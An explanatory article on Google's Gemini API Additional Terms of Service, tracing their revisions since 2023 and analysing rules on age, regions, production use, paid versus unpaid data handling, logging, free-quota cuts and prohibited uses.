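# Google's Gemini API Additional Terms of Service and Their Revisions Since 2023

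## What the terms are and how they have been revised

The Gemini API Additional Terms of Service are the contract that developers accept when they build software on Google's Gemini models. Google published the first version in May 2023, under another name, and has replaced it at least 17 times since. The current version, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 23 March 2026.

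An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed way for one program to send a request to another and get an answer back. With the Gemini API, a developer's program sends a prompt (text, an image, a document) over the internet to Google's servers, along with a key that identifies the developer's project. A Gemini model on those servers produces a response, which is sent back to the program. Because the model stays on Google's servers, a shop can run a Gemini chatbot on its website without owning a model or the hardware for one, but it must follow Google's terms.

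### The products and their names

Google announced the forerunners of today's products, the PaLM API and MakerSuite, on 14 March 2023. The PaLM API gave developers access to PaLM, the family of language models that came before Gemini. MakerSuite was a companion browser tool for refining prompts, generating synthetic data, tuning a model for a special task and exporting the finished prompt as code, according to *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023). At first, only selected developers had access. A free public preview opened to developers in the United States on 11 May 2023, according to *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* (James and Tokumine, 2023). The first version of the contract, Google's *PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service* (2023), is dated 10 May 2023.

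The Gemini API followed on 13 December 2023. *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Gokturk and Banks, 2023) presented it together with Google AI Studio, a free web tool for writing prompts and getting an API key. 9to5Google (2023) identified AI Studio as the former MakerSuite. Google issued a new version of the contract the same day and another on 15 February 2024. The contract still used the old product names in September 2023, but the February version, *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2024), did not, so Google changed the title in either the December or the February version.

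Google decommissioned the PaLM API on 15 August 2024, some months after removing its name from the terms. During those months, the renamed terms could cover the API only through a catch-all for other Google developer services "that reference these terms".

### The layers of contract

A developer has to accept two documents. One is the Google APIs Terms of Service (the API Terms), a general contract for Google's developer interfaces covering credentials, ownership, liability and termination. Google (2021) last modified it on 9 November 2021, before the PaLM API or the Gemini API existed. The other is the Additional Terms, which contain the rules specific to Gemini and all the revisions since 2023.

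Google also incorporates other documents by reference. In the API Terms, it defines "the Terms" as the general contract plus any additional terms, any terms in an API's documentation, and the applicable policies and guidelines. In the Additional Terms, it names several of these, including the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, the list of available regions, the pricing page, and a data processing addendum for paid use. It also applies the payment sections of the Google Cloud Terms of Service, because Google Cloud's billing system collects the payments.

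If the API Terms and the Additional Terms conflict, the Additional Terms prevail, but only on the point of conflict. Google sets no order of precedence between the Additional Terms and the policies they incorporate, so a developer should assume that both are binding.

The order of precedence matters for stored answers. Under the API Terms, a developer may not keep cached copies of content for longer than the limit set in the cache header, a line in the server's reply. The Additional Terms allow longer storage for "grounded" answers, for which Gemini draws on Google Search or Google Maps. An application may keep the text in a user's chat history for up to two years if the answer came from Search and up to six months if it came from Maps. These longer periods override the cache header. Google states this explicitly for Maps, but for Search the developer has to rely on the general order of precedence.

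Until May 2024, the Additional Terms forbade developers to use Gemini to power another API. Google then removed that sentence, which allowed developers to build services that have an API but do something substantially different from Google's API. Developers still cannot resell plain access to Gemini through their own interface, because the Additional Terms are now silent on the matter and the API Terms still apply where the two do not conflict. The API Terms bar sublicensing, and they bar offering third parties an API Client (the contract's name for a website, application or other service built on the API) that works substantially like Google's API.

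Because the terms are layered, two complaints from the same customer can also fall under different laws and courts. Suppose a company in Germany contests an invoice and, separately, the suspension of its API key. The invoice dispute falls under Google Cloud's regional rules on governing law and disputes, which the Additional Terms incorporate. The suspension dispute falls under the API Terms, which specify California law and the courts of Santa Clara County, at least on the face of the contract.

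The Gemini API terms are easy to confuse with two other Google contracts. Google's general Terms of Service cover people who chat with the Gemini app, whereas most developer API products have their own terms, as Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* notes. Google now marks the API and AI Studio as "not for consumer use". Until 22 May 2024, consumers accepted a separate document with a very similar title, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which made confusion more likely. On that day, Google moved AI matters into its general terms and retired the document for everyone except business partners whose signed agreements refer to it.

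Google Cloud also offers the Gemini models to businesses, through a managed platform long known as Vertex AI. The Additional Terms exclude direct use of Google Cloud services, so two programmers who send the same prompt to the same model and pay through the same billing system can fall under different contracts, depending on which interface they use. Google is phasing out the Vertex AI name. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, shows that Google replaced it with "Gemini Enterprise" names in its Maps Platform terms in May 2026, and Google Cloud now publishes *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

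### The dated versions

Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) listed 15 superseded versions as of 20 November 2025. The versions of 20 November 2025, 18 December 2025 and 23 March 2026 bring the total to 18.

Some revisions changed very little. The version of 20 September 2023 differs from that of 28 August by one paragraph on tuning data. In the version of 20 March 2024, Google only changed "Private Preview" to "Preview", which extended a ban on using unfinished services in live products. Two larger changes followed that May. Google reorganised the contract around the difference between paid and unpaid services in the version of 2 May, and added special rules for Europe in the version of 14 May. The next large rewrite was in place by Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 20 May of that year.

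Some changes can be placed only between two dates. The table enters these at the later date and names the earlier one.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | Google permits testing and prototyping only, during a public preview |
| 28 August 2023 | Google permits live products, discloses human review of prompts, and bans clinical use and powering another API |
| 20 September 2023 | Google adds a paragraph on tuning data |
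| 13 December 2023 | Launch day of the Gemini API; may already have the new product names |
| 15 February 2024 | Since 20 September 2023, Google has adopted the Gemini API and Google AI Studio names and barred "Private Preview" services from live products |
| 20 March 2024 | Google extends that bar to all "Preview" services |
| 2 May 2024 | Google separates paid from unpaid services, adds payment terms and states that it won't claim ownership of output |
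| 14 May 2024 | Google adds rules for the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, and drops the ban on powering another API |
| 20 December 2024 | May contain some of the changes entered at 20 May 2025 |
| 5 February 2025 | The same |
| 3 April 2025 | The same |
| 20 May 2025 | Since 14 May 2024, Google has added terms for Search grounding and a new rule on Cloud Billing accounts, widened the ban on reverse engineering and removed the bar on "Preview" services in live products |
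| 25 September 2025 | May contain some of the changes entered at 23 March 2026 |
| 7 October 2025 | The same |
| 17 October 2025 | The same |
| 20 November 2025 | The same |
| 18 December 2025 | The same |
| 23 March 2026 | Since 20 May 2025, Google has limited use to professional or business purposes, added clauses on AI agents, Maps grounding and robots, and borrowed more of Google Cloud's payment terms |

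Google's terms page was still dated 23 March 2026 on 29 October 2026. ConductAtlas logged changes to the page over the summer, but these were to an advertising banner. In June, a line about the Interactions API, one of Google's newer developer interfaces, replaced one about a research feature. In August the banner switched to announcing Gemini 3.7 Flash, and by September it named Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google wrote the terms around services and mentions no model by version, so new models don't require new terms. The March text therefore applied to Gemini 4 Argon when Google (2026) made it generally available on 13 October.

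### Changes, notice and the archive

The API Terms allow Google to modify any part of the contract. Google promises to post notice of changes in the API's documentation, on the website of the API Terms or in its developer console. It doesn't promise to e-mail developers, and it advises them to check the Terms regularly. Changes never apply retroactively, and most take effect no sooner than 30 days after Google posts them. Changes that address a new function of an API or are made for legal reasons take effect immediately. Developers who object to a change can stop using the API, but continuing to use it counts as acceptance.

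The 30-day rule goes back to 2014, according to Google's (2021) summary of changes to the API Terms. As worded, the rule should also cover the Prohibited Use Policy and the other incorporated policies, since these count as part of "the Terms". The Additional Terms set a separate rule for prices, which take effect 30 days after posting unless Google specifies otherwise, with no waiting period for a new paid service.

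The 30-day wait protects developers only when no exception applies, and the exception for new functions may apply often, because several versions coincide with launches. The version of 17 October 2025 came out a day before C# Corner's *Google Brings Grounding with Google Maps to the Gemini API* (2025) reported that feature, and Google (2026) introduced prepaid and postpaid billing plans on 23 March 2026, the date of the current version. Applying terms immediately to a new feature does little harm, because nobody has built on it yet. Revising rules for existing features in the same document is more of a problem. On a strict reading, those revisions should wait 30 days while the rest applies at once, but the document has only one date at the top.

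In the version of 14 May 2024, Google required developers to use only Paid Services when offering an API Client to users in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. If Google made this change for legal reasons, a developer who was serving French users on the free quota that morning was in breach at once. Otherwise, the developer had at least 30 days from the posting to comply. Google gave no reason for the change in the text. It is also unclear whether 14 May was the date of posting or the date the change took effect, because Google labelled this version "Last updated" and the 2 May version "Effective". If the change took effect on 14 May and was made for other reasons, Google would have had to post it by mid-April to comply with the 30-day rule, before the 2 May version had itself taken effect.

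The archive can't settle the point. It lists dates, each with a link to the old text, so a developer can compare two versions and find, for instance, that a prohibition disappeared between 2 and 14 May 2024. But Google doesn't explain what changed or why, or record when it first posted a version. It documents changes to the API Terms better, with a section-by-section summary that includes even the replacement of "personally identifiable data" with "personal data" in 2021.

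The archive also omits the version in force. An earlier copy of the list, from 17 September 2025, ends at 3 April 2025, although the terms of 20 May had applied for almost four months. Third parties fill some of the gaps. AboutCode's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service 2025*, an entry in a public database of software licences, preserves the May text, and ConductAtlas stores dated captures of the live page. Google's archive also includes none of the documents the terms incorporate, which is a bigger gap. A developer trying to establish what the contract required on a given day in 2024 would also need the region list, the Prohibited Use Policy and the pricing page as they stood on that day.

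## Who may use the services, where and for what purpose

In May 2023, adults could try the PaLM API for personal purposes but could not launch a product with it. Google now permits products, but the terms, read literally, no longer permit personal use. Google has also changed the rules on the age and location of an app's users, and some of the new wording is hard to apply.

### Age

Anyone who uses the Gemini API or Google AI Studio must be at least 18, as in the first version of the terms. Google checks ages for AI Studio and, according to its list of available regions, may turn away visitors who are under 18 or haven't verified their age on their Google Account.

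Adult supervision does not change the age requirement. In *Are there any age restrictions for using Google AI Studio?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, dohunkm3 asked whether elementary school pupils could practise through an adult's account. The reply was that AI Studio is only for people aged 18 or older. The wording of the terms supports this, since a pupil who types prompts into a teacher's account is still using the service.

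The rule for an app's users has changed more. In May 2023, Google required developers to limit their apps to adults. It also barred them from using the API in any site or service "directed to children" under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects children under 13. These rules affected few people at the time because Google allowed only testing, and an app's users were mostly the developer's colleagues.

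On 28 August 2023, when it first allowed live products, Google replaced both rules with one. Since then, an app may not be directed towards people under 18 or be "likely to be accessed by" them. This changed the test from the age of each user to the app's audience. If a 16-year-old lied about her age to open a tax calculator, the developer would arguably have broken the May rule by allowing a minor to use the app. The developer would not break the August rule, because teenagers aren't likely to use a tax calculator.

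The new test is stricter, however, for apps that appeal to teenagers. In May 2023, the maker of an exam quiz could have complied by checking every user's age. Since August 2023, Google has barred a quiz directed towards teenagers even if the age check works.

The terms therefore rule out a homework helper for pupils aged 15 to 18. They contain no exception for parental consent or for a contract with a school. Restricting the app to 18-year-olds probably wouldn't make it acceptable either, because their 17-year-old classmates have the same homework and would have reason to use it. Mochio, who wanted to build educational apps for pupils aged 14 to 18, asked on Google Cloud's community forum whether Google planned to relax the rule (*Will there be relaxation of Age requirement of Gemini api?*). A reply defended the age limit as a way to protect younger people from misuse of AI.

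That can't be the whole explanation, because Google lets minors use its own Gemini app, with added content filters meant partly to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or playing a harmful character. A 15-year-old can therefore get essay help from Google's chatbot but not from a school app built on the Gemini API. Google may trust its own filters more than those of thousands of outside developers.

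A general recipe app is harder to judge. It isn't directed towards teenagers, but if it becomes popular, some will use it. The more sensible reading of "likely to be accessed" is that minors make up a real part of the expected audience, though Google gives no percentage or list of factors. If the phrase meant that at least one minor will probably open the app, Google would have banned almost every successful product for the general public. On the more sensible reading, the developer could launch the recipe app without an age check, but should be cautious about adding a section on cheap meals for school pupils.

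The developer of an AI VTuber, an animated character that answers viewers' comments during live streams, had a similar problem. In the forum post *Clarification*, the developer asked whether an on-screen disclaimer was enough or whether the stream needed YouTube's age restriction. The restriction is much safer, because a disclaimer doesn't keep teenagers out. The developer also asked about recordings. The rule probably doesn't apply to them, because it covers websites, apps and services that use the API, and a finished video no longer sends anything to Gemini. By the same logic, a teacher could generate worksheets with the API and hand them out to a class of 15-year-olds.

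### Place

Developers may use the services only in the countries and territories on Google's list of available regions. Since August 2023, the terms have also barred them from offering their apps to users anywhere else.

The list left out most of Europe at first. In the forum thread *Currently AI studio is only available in a limited few countries*, one user complained after six weeks of waiting that "we're falling behind", and others replied that expansion was in progress. The user dimale17 reported in *Generative AI SDK from Greece* that Google's sample project worked in India but produced an error in Greece.

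Google announced the opening to the EEA, Switzerland and the UK on 14 May 2024, at its annual developer conference. *Google I/O 2024 recap* (Banks, 2024) put the total at over 200 countries and territories. Kosovo, Greenland and the Faroe Islands were added on 19 February 2025, according to Apidog's *Release notes* (2025), a copy of Google's API changelog. Albania and Andorra were not on the list Google published in September 2024 but have since been added. By June 2026, the list included Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island, but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran. Google advises people in places not on the list to try Gemini through Vertex AI, which has its own contract.

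In *Google AI Studio / Gemini API Unavailable in Réunion Island*, a user argued that Google had left Réunion out of the available regions by mistake, since it is part of France, and that people there had to use VPNs to reach a service they were entitled to. Another user then reported the same problem in French Polynesia. Google's June 2026 list of available regions includes Réunion but not French Polynesia. It lists Réunion and French Guiana separately from France, which suggests that "France" covers only the European part of the country. If so, Guadeloupe and Martinique are not available regions, although they are part of France just as Réunion is.

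When Google announced that it was opening the Gemini API to Europe, it also required apps offered to users there to use only Paid Services. This took nothing away from developers who had kept to the terms, since anyone serving French users before then had already broken the region rule, whether they paid or not. The question of 30 days' notice therefore matters much less for this change than the wording alone suggests.

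If a free app runs on a server in the United States, uses the free quota and has users in France, its developer must either run it through a Google Cloud project with an active billing account or keep French users out. The rule depends on where the users are, regardless of where the server or the developer is. It applies even if the users pay nothing, because "Paid Services" refers to the developer's arrangement with Google. A programmer in Paris may therefore use the free quota to serve customers in Brazil but not in France, although the data terms of Paid Services apply to her even on the free quota.

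Google doesn't define when an app counts as available to users in a given place. Anyone in Lyon or Hong Kong can open a hobby project on the open web, whether or not its maker wants visitors from there. Read strictly, the terms require every public app to block the places missing from Google's list, and those on the free quota to block 32 European countries as well. A looser reading would cover only apps that seek users in those places or knowingly serve them. A developer who wants to be safe has to follow the strict reading.

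### Production use and previews

The first version of the terms prohibited all "external or production use", so even a small trial with outside users was a breach. From 28 August 2023, developers could put apps into production, though Google warned that it might limit request rates.

Google then made an exception for unfinished services. At first, it barred only "Private Preview" services from production use. These were open to selected developers, as the name suggests. In March 2024, Google extended the bar to all "Preview" services, which affected far more developers because Google often releases new models as public previews first. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in preview on 9 April 2024 and became generally available on 23 May, according to Apidog. For those six weeks, developers could test the model but couldn't run a live product on it.

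Together, the bar and the paid-only rule left very little choice for apps aimed at Europe. On 14 May 2024, Google introduced billing for Gemini 1.0 Pro but not yet for 1.5 Pro or 1.5 Flash. Since both newer models were unpaid previews, a live app for French users had to use 1.0 Pro.

The bar on production use covered services "identified as 'Preview'", but Google also used the label "experimental". On 11 December 2024, while the bar was still in force, it released a model called Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental "for public preview". A developer could conclude from the model's name that production use was allowed, even though the release notes suggested otherwise.

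By 20 May 2025, Google had removed the ban, along with the sentence that permitted production use. It may have done so in the version of 3 April 2025. The next day, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with billing enabled, and developers have little reason to pay for a model they can't put into a product. But this is a guess, since the versions of December 2024 and February 2025 also came within a day of model launches.

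The terms no longer explicitly allow production use, but Google clearly expects it. The clause on agentic services, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, makes developers responsible for supervising such a service if they use it "in production environments".

### Professional and business use

Under the current terms, AI Studio and the Gemini API are for developers building with Google's models "for professional or business purposes, not for consumer use". Google appears to have added this sentence in the version of 18 December 2025, based on a dispute on its developer forum in March 2026.

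When Google published new terms on 23 March 2026, users in the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* had been complaining about AI Studio's safety filter for almost two weeks. One of them found the consumer-use sentence in the new terms and concluded that Google had changed the user agreement instead of listening. For comparison, this user quoted the old sentences on production use and previews, which had been gone for at least ten months. Another user remembered seeing "not for consumer use" before. A check of the version of 20 November 2025 turned up no such limit, which suggested that the sentence was new, but someone then quoted the same sentence from the version of 18 December.

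The user who had relied on the November text accepted the correction, explaining that the text had appeared as the last archived version before the current one. Gaps in Google's archive made this an easy mistake. The sentence was nearly three months older than the thread, so it can't have been a response to these complaints.

Google had publicly made a similar distinction a few weeks before it added the sentence. Around the start of November 2025, it withdrew Gemma, its family of smaller open models, from AI Studio after Gemma generated a false criminal allegation against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. According to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google described AI Studio as a developer tool whose users must attest that they are developers, and objected that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Google was discussing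 one model, not its contract, but the new sentence closely matches that objection.

The sentence excludes people who use AI Studio as a free chatbot, and Google also had a financial interest in excluding them. In June 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that heavy users considered the free AI Studio more generous than Google's AI Pro subscription, which cost $19.99 a month.

It is unclear how far the exclusion goes. One user in the forum thread pointed out that there was no explicit "you may not", but Google put the sentence at the top of a section called "Use Restrictions", so it is risky to treat it as only a description of the product. It can hardly forbid apps for consumers, because elsewhere in the terms Google sets detailed rules for developers' end users, including how long an app may keep their chat history. The recipe app is therefore safe on this point if a company builds it as a business.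 A hobbyist who writes a program to sort her own recipes is in a worse position because, although she is a developer, her purpose is neither professional nor commercial.

A novelist who drafts chapters in AI Studio for a living has a professional purpose, but she isn't building with the model as a developer does. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users objected to a remark they attributed to Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI Studio at Google, that the tool is meant for programming. They argued that Google had just added a tab for generating music, so it could hardly object to creative work as such. That is a fair point about the product, but it is weaker as a reading of the contract because a developer may want to try out a music model before putting it into an app. A professional novelist can arguably claim that the terms allow her use, while an amateur has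 almost no basis for that claim. Both uses would be more clearly permitted in the Gemini app.

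## Paid and unpaid services, and what Google does with the data

In 2023, the first terms let Google and its affiliates use every developer's submissions to improve their own products, services and machine learning technologies. The terms barred developers from submitting confidential or personal information, such as names, phone numbers, addresses or birth dates.

In the version of 28 August 2023, Google disclosed that human reviewers might read and annotate prompts and responses. It promised to disconnect this material from the developer's Google Account and API key first. Reviewers could still see personal information in the prompt itself, such as a customer's name in a letter the developer had pasted in. The ban on personal information would prevent this if developers obeyed it, but Google allowed live products in the same version, which made the ban much harder to obey because the maker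 of a support chatbot can't control what customers type.

When the Gemini API launched in December 2023, ZDNET's *What developers trying out Google Gemini should know about their data* (2023) warned that Google might train its models on data from free use. A Google spokesperson told ZDNET that human review was "a necessary step of the model improvement process". Google did not train on customers' data in Vertex AI, but moving there protected only a developer's later prompts, because Google would keep using the data from AI Studio.

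### The two regimes

On 2 May 2024, Google separated Paid Services from Unpaid Services. Billing began on 14 May, so there may have been no Paid Services for the first twelve days.

Unpaid Services, such as the API's free quota, still follow roughly the 2023 rule. Google uses prompts and responses to improve its products and machine learning technologies, including products it sells to businesses. Human reviewers may read them after Google disconnects them from the developer's account, API key and Cloud project. The terms set no limit on how long Google may keep this material and still tell developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information.

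For Paid Services, Google doesn't use prompts or responses to improve its products. Prompts here include any system instructions, cached content and uploaded files. Google handles this data under a data processing addendum, which makes it a "data processor", a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

It doesn't cover data about how a developer uses the service, such as token counts, IP addresses, device identifiers and records of safety filter triggers. Google collects this data under separate terms that treat it as a controller, meaning that Google decides why and how to use the data. Google may also store paid prompts temporarily in any country where it or its agents have facilities, so paying doesn't guarantee that a company's data stays in one country.

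### Logs and retention

The paid terms of May 2024 didn't mention logging. Google later announced by e-mail that it would log paid prompts and responses from 13 December 2024. In the e-mail, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Preview*, Google promised to keep the logs for 55 days, use them only to detect abuse and make legally required disclosures, and not train models on them. Google's archive has no version of the terms dated 13 December, but it has one dated 20 December, so the change may have come a week late.

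Willison thought the part about legal disclosures meant that somebody could subpoena Google for a developer's logged calls. The retention period had apparently gone up from 30 days to 55, but he had trouble finding the older figure in writing, so he wasn't sure how much had changed. His concern about subpoenas is reasonable, because although Google can only hand over prompts it still has, it keeps logged prompts for 55 days.

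The contract specifies only a "limited period of time" for retention. *Abuse monitoring*, a Google documentation page whose guidelines developers accept by using the API, gives the period as 55 days for prompts, added context and responses. Authorised employees may read anything that safety filters or abuse detection systems flag, so paying doesn't rule out human review, but it does limit that review to enforcing Google's policies.

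Developers can also keep logs of their own. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these are separate from Google's abuse logs and are available for projects with billing enabled. They are on by default for the Interactions API, and for ordinary content generation in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. The default retention period is also 55 days, but developers can shorten it to 28, 14 or 7. Shortening it does not affect the abuse logs, so a company that chose seven days could not truthfully promise its customers that no copy of their prompts would be kept longer.

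Paying developers also give up some of their protection if they share a dataset of their logs with Google. The data terms for Unpaid Services, which allow human review, then apply to that dataset. Google describes sharing as a choice but also mentions an "option to opt-out during dataset creation", so developers should check that setting before they save a dataset.

Under the newer Contributor Tier, developers get up to 50% off the token price of some models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if they let Google use their data under the terms for unpaid services. The Additional Terms don't mention this arrangement. They define a call through a project with active billing as a Paid Service, and Google promises not to use content from Paid Services to improve its products. Presumably the developer's consent overrides that promise. It is less clear whether a developer could use the discount for an app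 with French users, for whom Google requires Paid Services. The developer would be paying, but Google would still be using those users' prompts under the unpaid terms.

### Tuning data and grounded answers

Tuning means training an existing model further on a developer's own examples so that it does a particular task better. Since 20 September 2023, Google has promised to use material uploaded for tuning only for that purpose. Google may keep the material to re-tune the model when the supported models change, and deletes it when the developer deletes the tuned model.

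This promise appears among the rules for Unpaid Services, a placement Willison found confusing in October 2024. He then discovered that tuning cost nothing on either the free or the paid plan, which may explain the placement. The promise is an exception to the general rule for free use. If a student who hasn't set up billing uploads 500 exam questions to tune a model, Google may not use them to improve its other products, but it may use the prompts she later sends to the tuned model.

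Different rules apply to answers that draw on Google Search or Google Maps. Google stores the prompt, any added context and the output for 30 days to create these answers, and may use them to debug and test the systems involved. For paid use of the API, the data processing addendum covers that testing. In the Maps clause, the developer "instructs" Google that it may use the data this way, probably because a data processor is supposed to act on its customer's instructions. Developers can keep their prompts out of this testing by leaving these features off.

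The 30-day period applies in addition to the general rules, so Google may still keep the same paid prompt in its abuse logs for 55 days.

### Three definitions of "paid"

In May 2024, Google treated a service as paid when it was charging the developer for it. AI Studio was free for everyone, so using it counted as unpaid, even for a developer who spent thousands of dollars on the API. Willison warned his readers about this. A reply in the forum thread *Data privacy in use Google AI Studio* suggested drafting prompts in AI Studio with only public data, then making the final adjustments through the paid API.

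By 20 May 2025, Google had changed the terms so that "all use" of the API and AI Studio counted as paid for data purposes once a developer activated a Cloud Billing account, even when the use was free. This let paying developers use AI Studio with confidential material, but Google didn't specify whose billing account counted or how it had to be connected to AI Studio.

Under the 23 March 2026 version of the terms, Google treats AI Studio as paid if the user's account has access to a Cloud project with an active Cloud Billing account or is a Workspace enterprise account (a business account for Google's office software). Google treats API calls as paid only when they go through a project with active billing.

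Since 14 May 2024, Google has applied the paid data terms to free use in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as well, so people there don't depend on any of these tests. Google gave no reason in the contract, but the strict data protection laws in these places probably explain the exception.

The exception applies "if you're in" one of these places. Read literally, the wording protects an American student during a semester in Berlin but not a German student during a semester in Texas. It is harder to apply to a company with programmers in both Berlin and Texas. For users who qualify, the paid rules on data should also replace the warning against submitting personal information, since that warning is part of the unpaid rules, but Google doesn't confirm this.

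The table shows which data terms apply in four cases under each version.

| Case | 14 May 2024 | 20 May 2025 | 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in the US has no billing and uses AI Studio and the API | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| A developer in the US has one billed project but calls the API from a second, unbilled project | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid |
| The same developer uses AI Studio free of charge | Unpaid | Paid | Paid |
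| A hobbyist in Germany uses AI Studio free of charge | Paid | Paid | Paid |

Developers who use a billed project for the live app and a free one for tests, as many would find natural, lost protection between 2025 and 2026. Under the 2025 wording, they could test with real customer data without Google using it to improve its products. Under the 2026 wording, the same tests fall under the unpaid terms, even if the developer has changed nothing. The new rule is easier to apply because an API key belongs to a project, not a person, but test projects set up in 2025 are worth checking again.

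The student's use of AI Studio would also become paid, even for her own essays, if a professor gave her access to a laboratory's billed project. It would become unpaid again when she left the laboratory and lost access. A university account might also protect her, but Google doesn't define "Workspace enterprise account" in the terms, so it is unclear whether education editions count.

### Working out which terms apply

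Some developers have had difficulty telling which data terms apply to them. In the forum thread *Google AI studio is unsafe for private data*, two users quoted different paragraphs of the same contract and reached opposite conclusions. The first later accepted the second's correction, but another user still wanted Google to confirm it.

The settings in AI Studio didn't help much. In a thread started by duckgo, *Data Privacy on AI Studio's Paid Plans*, a user whose organisation had a billing account looked for proof that his AI Studio prompts were protected. His project was marked "Tier 1", a paid level, so he concluded that they were protected. Then he saw an invitation to upgrade to a paid plan and a price list indicating that Google used data from free services. He decided not to trust AI Studio with confidential data. The 2025 terms probably protected him, but he had no easy way to confirm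 it.

Forum replies also conflicted. In *Google AI Studio Privacy Policy for Enterprise?*, TomS asked about an organisation's account and was told that access to one paid project was enough for the paid-service data policy to apply. In *When is the 'Paid Service' Data Policy Activated?*, amu_op asked about apps built inside AI Studio and was told that each app needed its own link to a billed project. Both replies could be right under the 2026 wording if such an app counts as use of the API rather than AI Studio. Google doesn't settle this in the contract, so linking each app to a billed project is safer.

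According to Google's *Billing* guide, prompts typed directly into AI Studio get the paid data terms as long as at least one API project has billing enabled. In *Does linking a Billing Account guarantee "No Training" in AI Studio*, a novelist asked whether a manuscript was safe when the screen displayed "No API Key". The novelist had linked a billing account to a project, which is enough under both the guide and the 2026 terms.

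Some cases remain uncertain:

- **Search in AI Studio.** The 2026 terms still describe grounding with Google Search in AI Studio as an Unpaid Service. Under the general definition, the same session is paid if the user has access to a billed project. The general definition is newer and more detailed, but a cautious user would run confidential searches through the paid API.
- **Free trials.** A user asked in *Gemini API usage under free trial cloud billing account* whether a trial counts as paid. The contract requires only an active billing account, which suggests that it does. But the billing guide puts free trials in the Free Tier, and since March 2026 Google has excluded Gemini API costs from its $300 trial credit.
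- **Empty accounts.** When prepaid credit runs out, Google stops all API calls from the linked projects and doesn't move them to the free tier, so their prompts don't slip into the unpaid regime. Free use of AI Studio is less certain, because Google doesn't explain whether a billing account without credit is still "active".

Developers outside Europe can get the paid data terms fairly cheaply, since the minimum prepayment is $5 and AI Studio remains free unless they connect a paid API key to it. But linking a billing account makes all of a project's API use chargeable, including use within the former free limits, as a reply to junkx explained in *Clarification on Gemini API Free Tier vs. Paid Tier after Billing Activation*. Developers can unlink the project to make it free again, but then they lose the paid data terms for its API calls.

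### The free quota and the December 2025 cuts

Developers who use the free quota give Google their data without any guarantee of how much service they will get. In June 2025, some worried that Google was about to restrict free access to AI Studio. Logan Kilpatrick responded that the free tier "isn't going anywhere anytime soon", as 9to5Google reported, and that millions of developers used the API's free tier. That tier didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time. Google must have added the model later, because developers complained in December that they had lost access to it.

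In the forum thread *Is Gemini-2.5-pro disabled for free-tier?*, one developer reported that the model had worked the day before but was no longer on the list. Others complained that Google had cut the free quota for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 250 requests a day to 20, which made one app unusable. One user wrote that there had been no blog post or email warning.

Google replied in the thread that it had meant to offer 2.5 Pro free for only "a single weekend" and now needed the capacity for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Nano Banana Pro, its image model. It told developers to expect a "highly unstable service" on the free tier and advised against using it for live products. The shortage of capacity plausibly explains the cuts. The weekend offer is a weaker excuse, since developers had built on the model while Google left it available, and neither explains the lack of warning.

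A more sympathetic critic, in *Gemini API Free Tier's Role*, accepted that new products had strained limited capacity. The critic, a developer, had spent a year recommending the free tier to students and beginners without a budget, while warning them that quotas could change unexpectedly. Google had already cut one image generation quota from 1,000 to 100. The critic also recalled Kilpatrick's concern that new developers might release an app and receive a very large bill, a risk that free access avoids.

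The cuts don't appear to have broken the Additional Terms, in which Google promises no minimum free quota. Its 30-day rule for price changes covers only the fees for Paid Services. The cuts also left the data terms unchanged. Google could use the remaining 20 daily requests just as it had used the earlier 250, and developers who left had no right under the Additional Terms to withdraw what they had already submitted.

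Google later added a preview of Gemini 3 Flash to the free tier, also with a limit of 20 requests a day, according to later posts in the thread. In 2026, it ended free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in AI Studio but kept free access through the API. According to a post in *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models*, the reason was again to save computing power for other models.

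## What developers may not build, and how the rules are enforced

Google lists most of the forbidden uses of Gemini in its Prohibited Use Policy, which also covers its other generative AI products. The Additional Terms contain a shorter list of bans for developers, on matters such as medical advice and competing models.

### The Prohibited Use Policy

Under the Additional Terms, developers must comply with the policy as well as the prohibitions in the API Terms. Under the API Terms, Google also expects developers to make their users follow the same rules, and a business must cover Google's costs if a user's misuse leads to a lawsuit. For example, if someone writes phishing e-mails with a company's Gemini-based writing app and a victim sues Google, the company would normally have to pay for Google's defence, even if it knew nothing about the e-mails.

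Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers four areas: illegal or dangerous activity; attacks on security; sexual, violent or hateful content; and deception. It bans, for example, malware, pornography and tracking people without their consent. Several of the bans on deception apply only if someone acts "in order to deceive". A speechwriting app is therefore acceptable even if its users never mention Gemini, but a user who sells the speeches as entirely human work would break the policy.

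The current Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, dated 17 December 2024, narrowed the ban on automated decisions, although Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the revision as a simplification that introduced no new policies apart from new language on exceptions. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as employment, finance and housing. The current version bans them only if they materially harm someone's rights and no human supervises them. A recruiter previously could not let Gemini reject job applicants, but may now do so if a manager supervises the rejections. Read literally, the new wording also lets a lender approve loans automatically, as long as a person supervises the refusals.

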